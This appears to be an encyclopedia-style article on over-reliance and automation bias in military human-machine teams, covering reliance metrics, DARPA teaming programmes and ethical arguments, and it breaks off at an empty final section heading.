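# Over-reliance on machine efficiency in military human-machine teaming

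## Human-machine teams in armed forces and the meaning of over-reliance

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's output. Armed forces form such teams because machines can watch more sensors and react faster than people can. They keep people in the team partly because of ethical objections to leaving lethal force to machines, and partly because AI-enabled systems are brittle (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, *What, Why and When?*, Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024). These systems fail in surprising ways, and an adversary can deceive them. Armed forces therefore count on the human to catch at least some of the machine's errors. Over-reliance means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy and the stakes of the decision warrant, and it defeats the purpose of having a human check that output.

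Military human-machine teams vary considerably. A fighter pilot may fly with "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that take tasks from the pilot and handle much of their own flying. The pilot hands over control of fast aircraft that are often out of sight. In an air-defence crew, people work with a radar and software that track approaching aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and in some settings launch interceptors. The crew must judge urgent classifications one at a time, sometimes within seconds. A staff officer may use planning software that proposes courses of action, which are plans stating which forces do what, when and by what route. The officer may have hours to compare them, but a flaw may only show once troops are moving. The planning software is a decision-support system, meaning that it gives a person an assessment, ranking or recommendation to accept or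 reject.

Not everyone agrees that all of these are teams. Rickli and colleagues reserve the word for machines that communicate in both directions, share a picture of the situation with their human partners and take on new roles as the task changes. They place existing systems on a scale from tool to teammate. Project Maven, the US programme that uses algorithms to flag objects in surveillance footage, falls between a tool and a collaborator, and the loyal wingman is closer to a teammate but does not qualify as one. They object that the British Ministry of Defence describes teaming so broadly that a drone operator with image-recognition software would qualify. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to decide what a teammate is, but the broad definition is more useful for studying deference, because people can defer to a simple tool as readily as to a sophisticated partner.

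### In the loop and on the loop

A machine with a "human in the loop" cannot act until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", it acts unless a supervising person stops it.

A single weapon can offer both arrangements. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system with the US Navy's ship-based Aegis. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threatening targets, and an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at any threat that meets set parameters, and the operator can only halt it. Aegis has equivalent settings under other names. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), an American policy paper, lists Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx close-range ship defence gun among systems, fielded for decades, that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

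A weapon's mode is a poor guide to its operator's judgement, partly because automation can enter before the decision to fire. Patriot and Aegis can leave identification to the operator or automatically label a radar track friendly, unknown or hostile, using evidence such as its position, speed and reply to an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator may therefore have full authority over the launch but depend entirely on software to determine whether there is a target. Approval also looks the same from outside whether or not the operator thought about it. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, Kahn and colleagues report, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

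Approval rates are also inconclusive evidence of over-reliance. A crew that approves 99 engagements in 100 may be approving out of habit, or it may be carefully checking a system that is right 99 times in 100. More informative indicators would be how long the crew had to decide, whether it could see evidence that the software had not already interpreted, and whether the engagements it refused were the machine's actual mistakes.

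### Efficiency and accuracy

Machine efficiency means how quickly a system produces an output, how many cases it handles and how many hours of staff work it saves. Accuracy means how often the output is right. People easily confuse the two because they usually describe a faster system as a better one.

Suppose a team of analysts classifies 20 radar tracks an hour and gets one wrong. Software then classifies 200 tracks an hour with the same error rate. Efficiency has risen tenfold and accuracy has not changed, but there are now ten mistakes an hour instead of one. If an officer needs three minutes to check each classification, checking all 200 takes ten hours, and the gain in speed disappears. The unit must either give up some of the efficiency or let most of the output through unchecked. Speed sometimes helps accuracy, for example when an earlier warning leaves time for a second look, but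 only if somebody uses that time to check.

Efficiency is also much easier to observe than accuracy. Anyone can count tracks per hour in real time, but measuring accuracy requires finding out what each aircraft really was, and in war that information may arrive late or never.

### Four outcomes of a warning

Software at an air-defence console may label an approaching aircraft hostile, and the label could be right or wrong. The operator can accept it and engage the aircraft, or reject it and hold fire.

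| | The label is right: the aircraft is hostile | The label is wrong: the aircraft is friendly or civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct reliance. The crew engages an attacker. | Commission error. The crew fires on people it should have protected or left alone. |
| **Operator rejects** | Rejection of good advice. The attacker may get through. | Correct self-reliance. The aircraft flies on unharmed. |

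A commission error means acting on wrong machine advice. An omission error means failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an operator waiting for an alert might do nothing about a hostile aircraft that the software never flagged. The table does not include omission errors because the operator has no label to accept or reject.

Researchers distinguish these errors from the habits that may produce them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. For example, an operator reads "hostile" and stops checking the aircraft's altitude or its IFF reply. Complacency is monitoring a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, so that the operator's attention is elsewhere when the software fails. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*,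 link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. But Kahn and colleagues apply "automation bias" to over-reliance in general, including omissions. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), observe that earlier researchers had mostly studied automation bias and complacency separately, and try to explain both through attention.

People can also err by rejecting machine advice that is better than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion, and it could explain why an operator dismisses a correct warning. It is not necessarily rarer than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to be helped and were misled by the AI in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. The percentages have different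 bases, and answering questions is very different from operating a missile battery. The study also found that the share of correct first answers that teams abandoned rose above 10 per cent when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. Military systems that present several machine outputs as if they were independent confirmations may carry a similar risk.

The goal is calibrated reliance, in which operators rely on a machine according to how accurate it is in the current conditions. If the software classifies aircraft well over open sea but badly near a civilian air corridor, a calibrated operator relies on it over the sea and questions it near the corridor.

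### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

Many studies define over-reliance by outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, gives the common definition that users over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Every commission error in the table is over-reliance by this definition.

An operator who agrees with a machine's label of an aircraft as hostile may not have relied on the machine. If the operator had already reached that conclusion independently, the label changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the user's first answer, and counts over-reliance only when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) similarly compares the machine's advice with the answer the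 person would have reached alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes simpler measures used in experiments, such as how often people switch to the machine's answer or how far they move a numerical estimate towards it. These measure the machine's influence, but not whether that influence was justified.

A more serious difficulty with measuring over-reliance by outcomes is that a person may reasonably follow a system that is usually right. Suppose the operator's own reading and the software's label conflict on 100 occasions, and the software is right on 90 of them. If nothing on the console distinguishes the ten mistakes from the rest, and both kinds of error are equally serious, the operator does best by following the label every time. An outcome-based count would record the ten wrong labels the operator accepted as over-reliance, although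 no other policy available at the time would have produced fewer errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a definition that avoids this result. They measure a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(*a* = *y*<sub>AI</sub> | *y*<sub>AI</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>H</sub>)

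Here *a* is the final decision, *y*<sub>AI</sub> the machine's recommendation and *y*<sub>H</sub> the person's unaided answer. The benchmark is the reliance level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information and seeks the best expected payoff. A person over-relies if their reliance level is above this benchmark and under-relies if it is below.

In the example the ideal level is 100 per cent, so the obedient operator does not over-rely. If the console also showed an altitude reading and an IFF reply that together exposed all ten mistakes, the ideal level would drop to 90 per cent. An operator who still accepted everything would behave the same way and make the same ten errors, but would now be over-relying because the evidence to catch them was available.

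An operator can follow the machine at the right overall rate and still make poor decisions. An operator who knows that the software gets one label in ten wrong, and so rejects ten in every 100 at random, would on average reject nine good labels and catch one bad one. That makes 82 correct decisions in 100, compared with 90 from accepting every label. Guo and colleagues call the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad "discrimination loss", and separate it from the loss caused by following the machine too often or too seldom. The distinction matters for remedies because telling operators to be more sceptical does not help those who cannot tell which advice to doubt.

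The ideal level of reliance also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If firing on a friendly aircraft is twenty times as bad as letting a hostile one pass, a "hostile" label that is 90 per cent likely to be right does not justify firing. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20, or 2, from firing and 0.9 from holding fire. The label would need to be right more than about 95 per cent of the time. In some occupations, caution is a safe default. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) points out that a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on ordinary care, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. For an air-defence crew, holding fire is not safe if the aircraft it ignores is about to attack.

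### What different kinds of evidence can show

Applying a standard like that of Guo and colleagues requires the operator's unaided answer, the error rates of both human and machine, and the information on the screen. Few people have all of these outside a laboratory. Theory can explain why operators might pay less attention to a reliable machine, but it cannot establish how often this happens in a given unit. Experiments come closest to proving cause, because the researcher decides when the advice is wrong and can record a participant's first answer before showing it. However, the participants are often civilians, and their mistakes do not cause deaths.

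In trials and simulators, military personnel use realistic equipment, but usually in small numbers and with observers present. These exercises may measure how fast a staff produces a plan without testing whether the staff would notice a bad one. Surveys reach more people, but they record what officers say they would trust, which may differ from what they do under pressure.

Accident investigations cover real weapons and deaths, often in great detail. But because they begin with a disaster, they do not count how often crews were right to follow the same system. Reporting on wartime use gives the only direct view of how these systems perform at scale against a live enemy, though much of it relies on anonymous accounts and official statements that outsiders cannot check. It also seldom establishes what the person who approved a strike knew or would have decided without the machine.

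## What military research programmes try to achieve

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to develop risky new military technology. Since 2019 it has started at least six programmes on how people and machines work together. DARPA usually announces a programme before research begins, to attract bidders. The announcements are good evidence of what the agency wants and how it plans to measure success, but not of how teams behave with the finished technology. Published results are scarcer, and most concern how well the machine performed or how much people said they trusted it.

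### Four aims

Armed forces hope human-machine teams will bring faster decisions, more force from fewer people, better decisions from combining human and machine strengths, and less danger to their own personnel. A single programme often pursues several of these aims. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) proposed software that would react at machine speed in close air combat, keep pilots safer and free them to direct many uncrewed aircraft.

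British and American planners both value speed. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, advise both countries' forces to seek "decision advantage", partly by sensing, planning and deciding faster. Their policy guide comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit group. The guide cites Ukraine's GIS Arta, software that distributes requests for artillery fire much faster than traditional methods. The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) hopes that a messaging system it tested in Texas in March 2026 will help forces detect threats and strike targets sooner. The US Air Force has tried to speed up planning through its DASH experiments.

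Getting more force from fewer people means giving each person more machines to direct. One operator controlled several systems at once in the Texas trial. DARPA's OFFSET programme, which Kaushal and colleagues cite, aimed to let small infantry teams control up to 250 air and ground vehicles. Checking each of 250 vehicles once, for ten seconds, would take one person almost 42 minutes. The team therefore has to supervise groups of vehicles and leave most individual movements to software. Kaushal and colleagues also expect headquarters staffs to shrink as software takes over their work, which would leave fewer people to notice a bad plan.

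The case for complementary strengths, according to Kaushal and colleagues, is that people generally do better when a task depends on context, and machines do better when it demands speed, precision, repetition or very large amounts of data. Timothy Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind the dogfighting research, told a 2021 conference that the agency wanted to find out which tasks suit people and which suit machines. He also said that there was no sharp line between the two, MeriTalk reported.

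Machines can also take risks in place of people, for example by flying into heavily defended airspace. This supports a moral case for teaming as well as a military one. But Kaushal and colleagues expect commanders to use some of the added safety to attempt manoeuvres they would once have considered too dangerous. They also warn that if a force depends on a small group of operators, an enemy has more reason to attack those operators, perhaps in their living quarters. The danger to personnel may therefore not fall as much as the number of people at the front does.

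Over-reliance undermines only one of the four aims, the benefit of human judgement. A commander who approves everything the software proposes still gets a fast decision, a large force and distance from the enemy. A military that measures its success in minutes saved or machines per operator could therefore lose the benefit of human judgement without noticing.

### Allied and Chinese aims

Many countries are developing similar technology. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) list loyal-wingman programmes in the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India. The benefits they claim for teaming overlap heavily with the four aims: better awareness and faster decisions, longer range and better survival for crews, and lower costs.

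The larger difference between countries may be who is meant to use the machines' advice. Kaushal and colleagues see an opportunity for British and American forces to give small units more independence. If software did the work of a large staff, a junior commander could plan and coordinate operations even after losing contact with headquarters. They say China's People's Liberation Army puts more emphasis on decision aids for senior commanders, who could then control tactical formations directly from theatre level. This is a Western reading of Chinese plans, which cites a study by the American research organisation RAND, and Chinese officers may use the software differently in practice.

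Over-reliance would probably harm the two styles of command in different ways. A junior officer in an isolated unit has few colleagues who might question the software, while a theatre commander has plenty but could misdirect many formations at once by accepting a wrong assessment.

### Trust in a dogfighting AI

DARPA launched Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 because a pilot who has to watch every move of an uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft cannot direct several of them. The agency expected real dogfights to be rare in future, but it chose dogfighting as the test because fighter pilots already use it to build skill and trust, and because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome.

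In DARPA's *ACE* programme description, the pilot may set the overall strategy, choose targets and select weapons, while the software handles manoeuvres and engagement tactics. The developers were to start with simple one-on-one fights, while instructor pilots monitored the software's progress. The fights would become harder only after human pilots were confident that the software could handle limited and predictable tasks. DARPA (2020) planned to move the tests from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size ones.

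Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, and the winning AI then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five to nil according to MeriTalk. DARPA (2023) later reported that ACE software had flown the X-62A, a specially modified F-16. In 2023 the software also flew that aircraft against an F-16 with a human pilot, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) presents this as the first test of its kind.

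The 2024 announcement describes the flights as progress in "trusted autonomy" but gives no measure of how much pilots trusted the software. Winning a dogfight does not measure trust, because a pilot may distrust software that wins or trust software that is about to fail. A more useful test would record whether pilots took over when the software was going wrong and left it alone otherwise.

### Helping people and machines understand each other

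Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a DARPA programme also announced in 2019, focused on how machines model the people they work with. DARPA's *Using AI to Build Better Human-Machine Teams* (2019) describes AI's inability to model its human partners as the biggest obstacle to effective teaming. The researchers wanted software with a "theory of mind", the ability to infer what people believe and want from their behaviour, so that it could predict what they would do and step in with advice.

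Elliott and Sandberg (2021), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, reported early results from a rescue game built in Minecraft. In one study, individual players received one of three kinds of training, and the software identified which from their behaviour alone 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed about a third of the time if the three kinds were equally common. In another study, 68 teams, each with a searcher, a medic and an engineer, had 15 minutes to save as many victims as possible. The software predicted players' actions with 74.7 to 99.2 per cent accuracy, depending on the action. In both studies the software only observed the players, so the results do not show how people respond to its advice.

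Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) addressed the opposite gap, in what the person knows about the machine. DARPA (2019) observed that autonomous systems cannot tell their users when a change in weather or light reduces their competence. DARPA's *CAML* programme page adds that they cannot report how complete their training is for a given task. The agency wanted systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it in a form people can easily understand.

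SpaceWar's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), a reprint of the announcement, includes an example from Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager. A passenger must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy in those conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 per cent accuracy from fewer than 100 attempts. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate would run from almost zero to 5.5 per cent. Even the upper limit is well below the first car's 10 per cent, so the passenger should choose the second car, provided that its earlier attempts resembled the coming journey.

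That proviso is the main difficulty with the approach. A machine's report about itself helps only if it remains accurate in unfamiliar conditions, where the machine is most likely to fail. Otherwise the operator has a second output to over-rely on. The defence company BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on this problem in software called MindfuL. Its first release could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for, according to BAE's statement in Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. Finding out whether operators made better decisions after such a warning would require an experiment with people.

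DARPA's Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility (EDGE) programme, announced in 2021, addressed the design of the operator's screen. DARPA's *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021) warned that when a machine fails, its human partners may quickly become overwhelmed, especially if they have grown used to relying on it. It cited recent airliner crashes that had killed hundreds of people after automated systems failed and pilots could not work out what was happening in time.

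Bart Russell, the EDGE programme manager, blamed designers' habit of reducing the operator's workload in the easiest way, by showing less information. The operator is then comfortable while the machine works but knows too little to take over when it fails. Russell still considered workload important, because an overloaded person also makes bad decisions. The programme planned tools for designers, including models that estimate how much an operator needs to know and a test rig for trying out interfaces early. A good interface would show how the system works, how close it is to its limits and what is happening around it. Because the announcement only describes plans, it is evidence that DARPA recognised the problem but not that the tools solved it.

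DARPA's Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) programme focuses on evaluating such teams. According to its programme page, researchers have studied human teams for over a century but have made little progress in evaluating teams that include machines. The programme proposes using generative AI to create "digital twins", simulated people with varied characteristics, who would work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military ones. Researchers would measure how many tasks the team completes compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to the simulated person's behaviour.

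Simulated people would make testing much cheaper, since a researcher could run thousands of teams without recruiting anyone. But the results would be useful for studying over-reliance only if the simulated people became careless in the same circumstances as real ones. Researchers could not judge this from task completion alone, because a simulated officer who approved every plan might complete more tasks than one who stopped to check.

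### Delegating decisions that have no right answer

DARPA began In the Moment (ITM) in 2022 to study when people will hand difficult decisions to an algorithm. The first subject was triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (DARPA, 2022) explains that ordinary methods of testing AI need an agreed correct answer, but experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat. DARPA borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers judge an algorithm by whether its line falls within the range of the experts' lines. Similarly, ITM would compare an algorithm's triage decisions with the range of decisions made by trusted people.

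Kitware, a software company that works on the programme, describes its method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model scores each available option on attributes that matter to human decision-makers. A simple calculation then picks the option whose scores are closest to those of a particular person. The attributes include "merit focus" (how far a medic takes into account a patient's responsibility for the incident) and "affiliation focus" (how far the medic favours patients from their own unit).

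In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether matching an AI system's priorities to a person's own affects trust. They recruited 75 members of the US Army and the Air National Guard, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. The researchers first measured each participant's priorities, then had participants review decisions by several AI systems, including one that closely matched those priorities and a baseline system that had no information about them. When participants had to choose between these two, they delegated to the matching system 85 per cent of the time.

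Participants were choosing between two AI systems, so the 85 per cent figure does not show that they would hand over that share of decisions they could make themselves. The link between shared priorities and trust was also modest. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings between participants.

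British researchers ran a related trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, using DARPA's equipment and methods. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants reviewed the choices of a lead medic whose priorities either matched their own or differed from them, and decided whether to delegate to that medic. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This kept participants' general opinions of AI from affecting their answers. It also means the trial measured willingness to delegate to what seemed to be a colleague, which may differ from willingness to delegate to a known machine. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results.

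The In the Moment programme makes over-reliance hard to measure by outcomes, because its researchers deliberately chose cases with no agreed right answer. They judge an AI by how well it matches the medic's priorities instead. But if a medic unfairly favours their own unit, an AI that matches them will favour it too, so the medic has no reason to notice the bias. Even when priorities are open to debate, many of the facts are not, and an AI that matches a medic's priorities can still misread a patient's blood pressure. Medics who trust the AI because it chooses as they would might check its facts less carefully.

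DARPA originally planned to move on to mass-casualty events in the second phase. Kitware, however, says the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. The stated goal is "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody approves or supervises individual decisions. The performance target is to raise people's preference for the matching system over a baseline from 60 to 85 per cent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives the target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be far more ambitious. The first wording fits the forced-choice experiments better.

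### Programmes still running in 2026

In the Moment has the clearest record of activity in 2026. Kitware described its second phase as current in January, and the 18 months that DARPA originally allowed for that phase would end around October. CAML and ASIST have both passed their planned end dates. *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes CAML as a four-year programme, and *CAML* (2023), a page by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), still listed it in March 2023. ASIST was due to end with the 2024 fiscal year.

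The status of the other programmes is less certain. ACE flights continued in 2024, but DARPA's ACE page, the EMHAT page and the EDGE announcement give no end dates. DARPA has also started a newer air-combat programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, for groups of aircraft that fight beyond visual range. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, a summary of budget plans, lists "minimal human oversight" of uncrewed aircraft as one goal.

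### Raising trust and calibrating it

A programme that aims to raise trust succeeds when people rely on the machine more, while one that aims to calibrate trust can also succeed by making people rely on the machine less where it is weak. Both goals appear in DARPA's documents, sometimes for the same programme. In its summary of ACE, DARPA begins with the goal of increasing trust in combat autonomy, and then promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" it.

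CAML and EDGE mainly aim at calibration, since both would give people reasons to doubt a machine at the right moment. ASIST, by contrast, had a target that aimed to raise trust. Elliott and Sandberg list a goal of more than 75 per cent of users reporting that they trust the software in the second phase, and more than 95 per cent in the third. The programme also measured team performance and how quickly teams adapted to surprises, but the trust target did not depend on how often the software was right. High reported trust, like a high approval rate, is ambiguous because people who never look for errors have little reason to report distrust.

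It can be reasonable to raise trust when people have too little of it. If pilots refuse to hand control to a system that flies better than they do, trusting it more would also make their trust better calibrated. DARPA planned to make ACE's fights harder only once pilots had confidence in the simpler ones, which was at least an attempt to base that confidence on the software's performance. Nurkin and Siegel similarly want operators to build trust through realistic trials in which they find a machine's breaking points. Such trials could lower trust as well as raise it, which makes them more informative than demonstrations in which the machine is expected to succeed.

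DARPA's managers distinguish between people's willingness to trust AI and whether that trust is warranted. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents the score for matching human priorities as a way to establish "appropriate trust". DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the agency's goal as AI that people are willing to trust and would "not be foolish" to trust. In the Moment's delegation target addresses willingness. To test whether the trust is foolish, researchers would also have to give participants a system that matches human priorities but makes factual errors, and count how many people still delegate to it.

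The EDGE warning also applies to how armed forces divide work between people and machines. Kaushal and colleagues advise them to delegate as many tasks as possible to machines and have people work at the limits of what machines can do. This is a sensible division of strengths, but it leaves people with the unfamiliar cases, and the more smoothly the machine handles everything else, the less practice they get in taking over from it.

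## Ethical arguments for teaming and the objections to them

The four main arguments for military human-machine teaming are that it protects soldiers, that it reduces mistakes and harm to civilians, that it keeps a responsible human in charge, and that a state able to spare lives this way ought to do so. Much of the debate is about autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action, but most of its arguments apply to teams too. Only some of these arguments depend on a person really checking what the machine proposes.

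### Centaurs and minotaurs

The defence analyst Paul Scharre makes the best-known case for teaming. He compares a good team to a centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body. In the podcast Conversations on Strategy, he described people and machines as parts of a "joint cognitive system". Sparrow and Henschke (2023) summarise his reasoning in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* before disputing it. Like Kaushal and colleagues, he assigns machines the tasks that require speed, precision or large amounts of data, and leaves unexpected situations to people, especially those involving a moral dilemma. He argues that in most cases such a team should outperform people or machines working alone.

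Scharre's model is the US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), a radar-guided Gatling gun. It could shoot down incoming fire without human help, but American doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of firing on friendly forces. Scharre accepts that faster combat may require some systems to fire unless a supervisor stops them.

Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to be "minotaurs" instead, in which machines direct people. One reason is that software can already identify targets and choose routes, while robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun. Armies may therefore find it easier to automate the officer's job than the loader's. Some civilian employers already divide work in a similar way. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms decide which goods people collect and from where. The argument dates from 2023, and rapid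 progress in robotics would weaken it.

The other reason is that soldiers are likely to defer to the machine. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure in a doorway as a threat, using data from drones and sensors that the soldier cannot see. The soldier is unlikely to contradict it. Once the software is accurate enough, contradicting it may be wrong, because a mistaken refusal endangers the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke think such advice will eventually have the force of an order. They suspect that C-RAM and the Phalanx ship gun are already minotaurs, because their operators are unlikely to overrule them.

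They give no figures on how often those operators refuse an engagement, so this is only a suspicion. But it explains how Scharre can treat C-RAM as a model centaur while they consider it probably a minotaur. Both sides agree that the operator has the authority to refuse but disagree about whether the operator uses it.

Sparrow and Henschke consider an objection to minotaurs, drawn from Immanuel Kant, that a machine cannot respect soldiers as people with purposes of their own and will treat them as mere tools. A related objection is that people are not free if they live under a power that cannot give them reasons. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine send soldiers to their deaths, because it seems to rank machines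 above people. They do not resolve the conflict between this intuition and the lives that minotaur teams might save, and they do not conclude that armies should reject minotaurs.

### Protecting soldiers

The argument from protection combines a moral premise, that commanders must not expose their troops to unnecessary risk, with a factual one, that a team with machines can do the same job with less exposure. If both are true, commanders should use such teams. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) gives the example of an infantry squad that sends an autonomous ground robot ahead. If the squad meets the enemy, the robot takes the risk that would otherwise fall on the soldier in front.

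One objection to teaming is that it removes soldiers from danger that would restrain them. According to Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, soldiers who had to risk their own lives to kill had a reason to hesitate. Soldiers who kill from safety depend more on their institution's discipline, and killing may become a matter of following procedure. This is a better argument for strengthening discipline when physical risk falls than for keeping soldiers in danger, which would be hard to justify just to make them hesitate.

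Alexander, a US Navy officer, argues that teaming may also burden soldiers psychologically. Moral injury is the damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Scharre suggests in *Army of None* (2018) that fewer soldiers would suffer it if machines did the killing. Alexander objects that people may identify closely with the machines they work with. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, sometimes held funeral-like rituals for them and, in rare cases, risked their own lives to protect them. An operator may also feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as a commander feels responsible for what a Marine does out of sight.

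Alexander also draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will feel remorse, and we would think less of him if he did not. Philosophers call it moral luck when we hold people morally accountable for something partly outside their control. An operator whose weapon kills a civilian could be in a similar position.

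Alexander acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. The nearest evidence comes from drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, while another found that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms. Physical distance evidently does not prevent distress. But drone crews take part in each decision to strike, so their experience may not predict how people feel when a machine decides.

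Over-reliance would probably increase the burden, because an operator who approved a strike on civilians without looking at the evidence on the screen cannot even tell himself that he was careful, as the lorry driver can.

### Fewer mistakes and less harm to civilians

People in combat have often killed those they should have spared, partly out of fear and anger. Machines feel neither, and engineers might make them follow the rules more consistently than people do. Giving machines a larger role in decisions could therefore reduce unjust deaths. Enemark finds this argument intuitively appealing but raises several objections in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee.

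One objection is that human frailty is the wrong benchmark. Advocates compare machines with people's past misconduct and ignore how much people might improve. If soldiers' conduct got worse, a machine could get worse too and still pass the test. A defender can reply that a commander must choose between the crews and machines available today, and should pick whichever will harm fewer people. That is a good answer for the commander, but a weaker one for a government planning ten years ahead, which could compare the machine with its best-trained crews and ask whether spending the same money on training would save more lives.

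Enemark also argues that if AI makes violence more common, that may outweigh any reduction in unjust harm per attack. AI could speed up attack and defence until people no longer understand what is happening, which would make wars more likely to escalate. He admits that neither side can easily prove its claims about future outcomes. Evidence from Somalia, Gaza and the 2026 war against Iran is more useful than further argument.

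A low overall error rate can also hide how errors are distributed among groups. In *War and Technology*, French imagines a triage system that makes fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of survival of one race or gender. She considers it unethical to deploy such a system, despite its lower error rate. The same reasoning applies to targeting software that rarely misidentifies anyone but makes most of its mistakes about one ethnic group, because that group bears most of the risk.

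French also describes an American tank commander in Somalia in 1992 who refused to fire on three tanks whose turrets were turning towards his unit, although his superiors and subordinates were urging him to. Children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks then climbed out of the hatches. French asks how much harder it would have been to hold back if an AI targeting system had also identified the tanks as urgent targets. The story shows that human hesitation can save lives, but not how often it does. If enemy crews had been in the tanks, the same hesitation could have endangered the commander's unit.

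A machine may also be reliable under one set of conditions and wrong under another. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities that flags as hostile behaviour that may be ordinary in the countryside. The algorithm still works as designed, and Filler blames the person who relied on its certification without considering where they were.

*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to two critics of these weapons, rejects both stubborn pessimism and blind optimism about the technology. It agrees with the critics that optimistic predictions come almost entirely from companies with a financial interest, and adds that states cannot leave it to those companies to decide whether a weapon is lawful. A state should be equally unwilling to accept a company's claim that its product makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

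### A duty to adopt

One argument for teaming is that a state ought to reduce unjust deaths if the drawbacks are acceptable, so it ought to adopt teaming if teaming would reduce them. A state that refused the technology would then need to justify its refusal. Filler imagines a commander who chooses a familiar human process over an AI-enabled one that would distinguish targets better. In his view, that commander is not innocent, having accepted avoidable deaths in order to feel morally safe. Sparrow and Henschke extend the duty to winning, arguing that an army with a just cause has strong ethical reasons to be as powerful as possible.

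The argument is valid, but states often have to decide before they know whether its factual premise is true. Filler himself says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody can understand. Yet he criticizes the cautious commander, who also prefers predictability. The two positions are consistent only if the duty begins after testing has shown how the system behaves in the conditions where the army will use it.

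ARI also notes that autonomy is most useful when communications fail or commanders need very fast decisions, but AI is most fragile and operators are most prone to automation bias in those same conditions. People are therefore least able to correct the machine's mistakes in these situations.

Any duty to adopt a human-machine team includes a duty to adopt its human part. Suppose trials show that software and ten analysts make fewer mistakes than twenty analysts alone. A state that buys the software but keeps only two analysts cannot appeal to those trials, because its team differs from the one tested.

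### Keeping a responsible human in charge

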